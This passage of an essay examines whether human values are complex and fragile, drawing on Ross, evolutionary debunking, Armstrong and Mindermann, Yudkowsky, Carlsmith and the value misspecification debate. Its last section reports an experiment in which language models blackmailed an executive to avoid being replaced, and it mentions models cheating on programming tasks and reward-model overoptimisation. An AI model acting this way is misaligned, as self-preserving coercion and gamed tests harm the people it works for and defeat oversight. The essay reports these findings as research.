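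His logic seems sound, since a person can have complex drives without having complex values. It is harder to say how many people fit his description. Most people who reflect on their impulses seem to rank them rather than try to get rid of them. A novelist may want to spend less time on funny websites until she finishes her book, but that doesn't mean she wants to stop finding them funny.

### Can evolution discredit the other values?

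Philosophers argued about whether human values are complex long before anyone measured that complexity in bits. W. D. Ross counted virtue, knowledge, pleasure and the fair distribution of pleasure as separate goods. He also thought that duties such as keeping promises do not follow from the duty to do good. In one of his examples, a man can keep a promise and produce 1,000 units of good, or break it and produce 1,001 for somebody else. Utilitarianism implies that he should break it, and Ross expected his readers to find that wrong. Frankena was also a pluralist, but his theory is much simpler than his list of goods suggests, since he based all moral duties on two principles, beneficence and justice.

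Pluralists treat intuitions about such cases as evidence. Some utilitarians reply that natural selection explains the intuitions well enough to undermine them as evidence. Joshua Greene interprets his experiments on trolley dilemmas this way. Peter Singer has argued that people recoil from pushing a man off a footbridge because their ancestors lived in small groups, where all violence happened at close range and nobody could kill by flipping a switch. If so, the recoil is a by-product of those conditions and not a guide to what is right.

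Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer developed the argument in the 2010s. In outline, it runs:

1. If natural selection would have given people a belief whether or not it was true, the fact that they hold it is no evidence for it.
2. Selection would have made people believe that they should favour themselves, their relatives and their allies.
3. It would not have made them believe that everyone's good matters equally, because acting on this belief helps strangers at one's own expense.
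4. So the argument discredits partiality but not impartial concern.

This leaves open what everyone's good consists in. De Lazari-Radek and Singer favour pleasure, but their argument has the same problem as Crisp's defence of hedonism, because selection explains the belief that pain is bad at least as well as it explains love of one's family. The philosopher Guy Kahane objects that if the argument works at all, it discredits the utilitarian's view of what is good along with everyone else's.

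Hedonists can answer that they know pain is bad by feeling it, so they don't depend on a belief that evolution gave them. This has some force, because a woman with toothache can hardly be mistaken about whether it hurts. But her toothache shows at most that pain is bad. To reduce Frankena's list to one item, hedonists also need to show that nothing else is bad. That requires an argument that discredits the rest of the list without also discrediting pleasure, and the appeal to evolution alone doesn't do this.

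The argument is in any case about what people ought to value. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad think it is far from obvious that anyone should align AI systems with human preferences, which include those of sadists. If they are right to worry, designers may have reason to aim at something other than human values, but human values could still be as complicated as Yudkowsky believes.

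### One person's behaviour, several sets of values

Wei Dai's argument relies on a distinction between what a person values and what she merely does. Watching her may not be enough to draw it, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward function, which contains her values, and a planner, which includes all her skills, biases and weaknesses and turns any reward function into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together.

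Suppose Maria visits her father every Sunday. Any of these explanations fits everything she does:

- She values nothing, and her planner would make her behave this way whatever her values were.
- She values exactly what she does. Each act she performs earns a reward of 1, every other act earns 0, and her planner picks the act with the highest immediate reward.
- She hates exactly what she does. Each act she performs earns −1, every other act earns 0, and her planner picks the act with the lowest reward.

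Occam's razor, scientists' usual rule of preferring the simplest of rival explanations, doesn't help here. Suppose the shortest program for Maria's behaviour takes a million bits, and an instruction such as "apply the planner to the reward function" takes 100. Adding this instruction to a program for any explanation that fits gives a program for her behaviour, so the explanation must take at least 999,900 bits. The three absurd explanations need only the program for her behaviour and a few short instructions totalling perhaps 300 bits, which makes them at most about 400 bits longer than the shortest possible explanation.

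The same holds for a sensible account that lists her love for her father, her laziness and her habit of underestimating traffic. If we reverse the sign of every value in it and give her a planner that aims for the lowest reward, her behaviour is the same and the description is only a few bits longer. Simplicity therefore gives little reason to prefer the account in which she wants her father to be comfortable over the one in which she wants him to be miserable but plans as badly as possible.

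More observation would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who already knows what Maria would do in every situation. This observer could still do a lot of damage by acting on her behalf. Whatever it does, there is a set of values that fits her behaviour and by which its actions are at least half as bad as the worst mistake it could have made.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible account is well above the minimum length. It would have to include the exact size of each bias. For example, people will pay more for goods after thinking about a high number from their social security card, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The account would also have to settle what counts as a bias, on which people disagree. These reasons support the conjecture but don't prove it. Even the proven part depends on using a reasonable programming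 language, because one could design a language in which the sensible account takes two characters.

People nevertheless judge each other's aims and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they did not get from observation alone. One example is the assumption that someone who loses at chess was probably trying to win.

These explanations of Maria's behaviour put the complexity in different places. If she values nothing, all of it is in her planner and her values could hardly be simpler. If she values exactly what she does, her planner is trivial and her values are as complex as her behaviour. So we can't tell from complicated behaviour whether Yudkowsky or Wei Dai is right. Asking people what they value helps only if we assume that they are sincere and know themselves fairly well. That is sensible, but we can't get it from behaviour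 and simplicity alone.

### When one value is missing

Yudkowsky's third claim is that a specification of human values can be nearly right and still produce a future with almost no value. In *Value is Fragile*, he imagines minds that have almost all human values but lack one. A mind without boredom replays a single perfect experience until the end of time. Another wants the feelings that people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels that it has helped a friend when it has no friends. A third doesn't care about conscious experience, so it makes real discoveries but nobody is there to enjoy them. He thinks each of these futures would be close to worthless, though he grants that some values could go missing with less damage. Elsewhere he suggests that a machine with 950 of the 1,000 bytes might achieve none of the value rather than 95 per cent of it.

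Whether this is right depends on how values combine. Suppose that a machine divides 100 units of resources between joy and novelty, but that its designers left out novelty, so it puts everything into joy:

| Worth of the future | Best possible | Machine that ignores novelty | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| joy + novelty | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| √joy + √novelty | 14.1 | 10 | 71% |
| joy × novelty | 2,500 | 0 | 0% |

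Value is fragile only in the last row, where joy is worth nothing without novelty. Even there, the loss depends on how much the machine can change. If it starts from an even split and can move only ten units from novelty to joy, the product is 60 × 40 = 2,400, which is still 96 per cent of the maximum.

Multiplication seems right for consciousness, since it is hard to see what a discovery is worth if nobody ever experiences anything. It is less obviously right for novelty, because a wonderful experience repeated forever may be much worse than a varied life and still be worth a good deal.

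The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses the closest thing to a formal argument for fragility that he has found. Two measures of value can agree in ordinary cases because those cases shaped both. A very powerful agent that maximises one measure searches far beyond those cases, where the two may no longer agree. If no agreement remains there, the outcome that scores highest on the first measure is no better on the second than matter arranged at random. Researchers call this extremal Goodhart, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control.

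Carlsmith does not consider the argument airtight, since somebody still has to show when and why the agreement breaks down. He also reports an objection from the researcher Katja Grace that Yudkowsky's examples are rather special kinds of small difference. That seems right, because removing consciousness is a large change even if it takes only a few bytes.

His main worry is that the argument applies to people too. Some of his friends would be content with a perfect experience that repeats for ever, or with life in an experience machine. If value is as fragile as Yudkowsky thinks, these friends are little better than paperclip maximisers from his point of view. Two utilitarians with slightly different definitions of pleasure would have the same problem with each other. The blogger Scott Alexander makes a similar point about moral theories, which agree about theft and charity but recommend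 very different things when taken to extremes. A utilitarian might fill the universe with rats on heroin, and a religious moralist might fill it with people who do nothing but sing hymns.

Yudkowsky could reply that people would come to agree if they reflected enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He doesn't believe that people are paperclip maximisers to one another, and expects that many of them would produce a far better future than paperclips. If that is true, value can survive moderate differences between agents, and it is less certain that a machine with nearly correct values would destroy it. He also traces much of the danger to the assumption that one agent will gain complete control. People with different values have always lived together, partly because none of them could remake the world alone.

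### Complex things that machines can learn

A thing can be complex and still be easy to learn with enough data. Nobody can write down a formula for recognising cats, for example, yet programs learn to do it from labelled pictures. Yudkowsky wants machines to learn human values, but he worries that the data may leave some of the 1,000 bytes undetermined, much as Maria's childhood left open whether she cared about her father's happiness or his smile.

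Language models have made this a practical question. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argues that researchers at Yudkowsky's institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected two separate difficulties. The first was to specify a function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would. The second was to make a machine care about the result. In an essay on wishes, Yudkowsky had imagined a device that is asked to get your mother out of a burning building and does so by throwing her out. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, generally did what people meant and gave reasonable answers to moral questions. Barnett concludes that the first difficulty is smaller than the institute expected, and that people could ask such a model whether an outcome is good.

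Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, expected a superintelligence to have trouble modelling reality accurately. Barnett had anticipated this reply and was careful not to claim otherwise. A machine can understand human values without expressing that understanding, whereas GPT-4 produces value judgments in plain English when asked. Barnett quotes someone at the institute admitting that this level of language ability came earlier than expected.

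Nate Soares gave a more substantial reply. He thinks the hard part is finding concepts that stay good when a very powerful agent pursues them as far as it can, and that being able to answer moral questions as well as a person is not enough. He thinks ordinary people can't find such concepts directly either. Barnett found this standard too high, because Yudkowsky had written in his essay about the judgments contained in an ordinary brain. Barnett is right about throwing mothers out of buildings, but people's answers about familiar cases don't settle the extreme ones, as Soares says.

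The second difficulty remains. Yudkowsky argues that a machine's false beliefs get corrected when they conflict with reality, but its bad values don't. A machine with wrong ideas about physics will build bridges that fall down, but one that is indifferent to people can build excellent bridges. Learning to reason well may therefore give a machine knowledge of many subjects at once, while no comparable process leads it from half of human values to the other half. Critics answer that developers provide this process through training. They can penalise a model for lying, and later for refusing to tell a lie that would save a life, so that its values become more detailed just as its knowledge does. This works only if the developers can tell good behaviour from bad, and only in situations that resemble the training.

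Evidence from more recent models supports both sides. In January 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a long document in ordinary English describing the character and values it wants its Claude models to have. The document is useful only because the models already understand words like "honest", which they learned from an enormous amount of human writing. So human values may take a very long program to specify from scratch, but a much shorter description for a reader who already knows the language.

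Understanding the words hasn't guaranteed good behaviour. In 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues put 16 language models in charge of a fictional company's email and let them find out that the company was about to replace them. Some blackmailed an executive to prevent it, after writing in their reasoning that this was unethical. Because the researchers made blackmail an obvious way out, the experiment doesn't show how often models would do this in ordinary use, but it does show that a model can identify an option as wrong and still choose it. The models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also suggest this.

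Soares's worry about strong optimisation has some experimental support too. In 2022 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI took a scoring function for text as the true standard and trained a second model to imitate it from examples. They then optimised a language model's answers to score well on the imitation. At first the answers also improved by the true standard, but with further optimisation they got worse by that standard, even as their scores from the imitation kept rising. The answers worsened less when the imitation was larger or trained on more examples.
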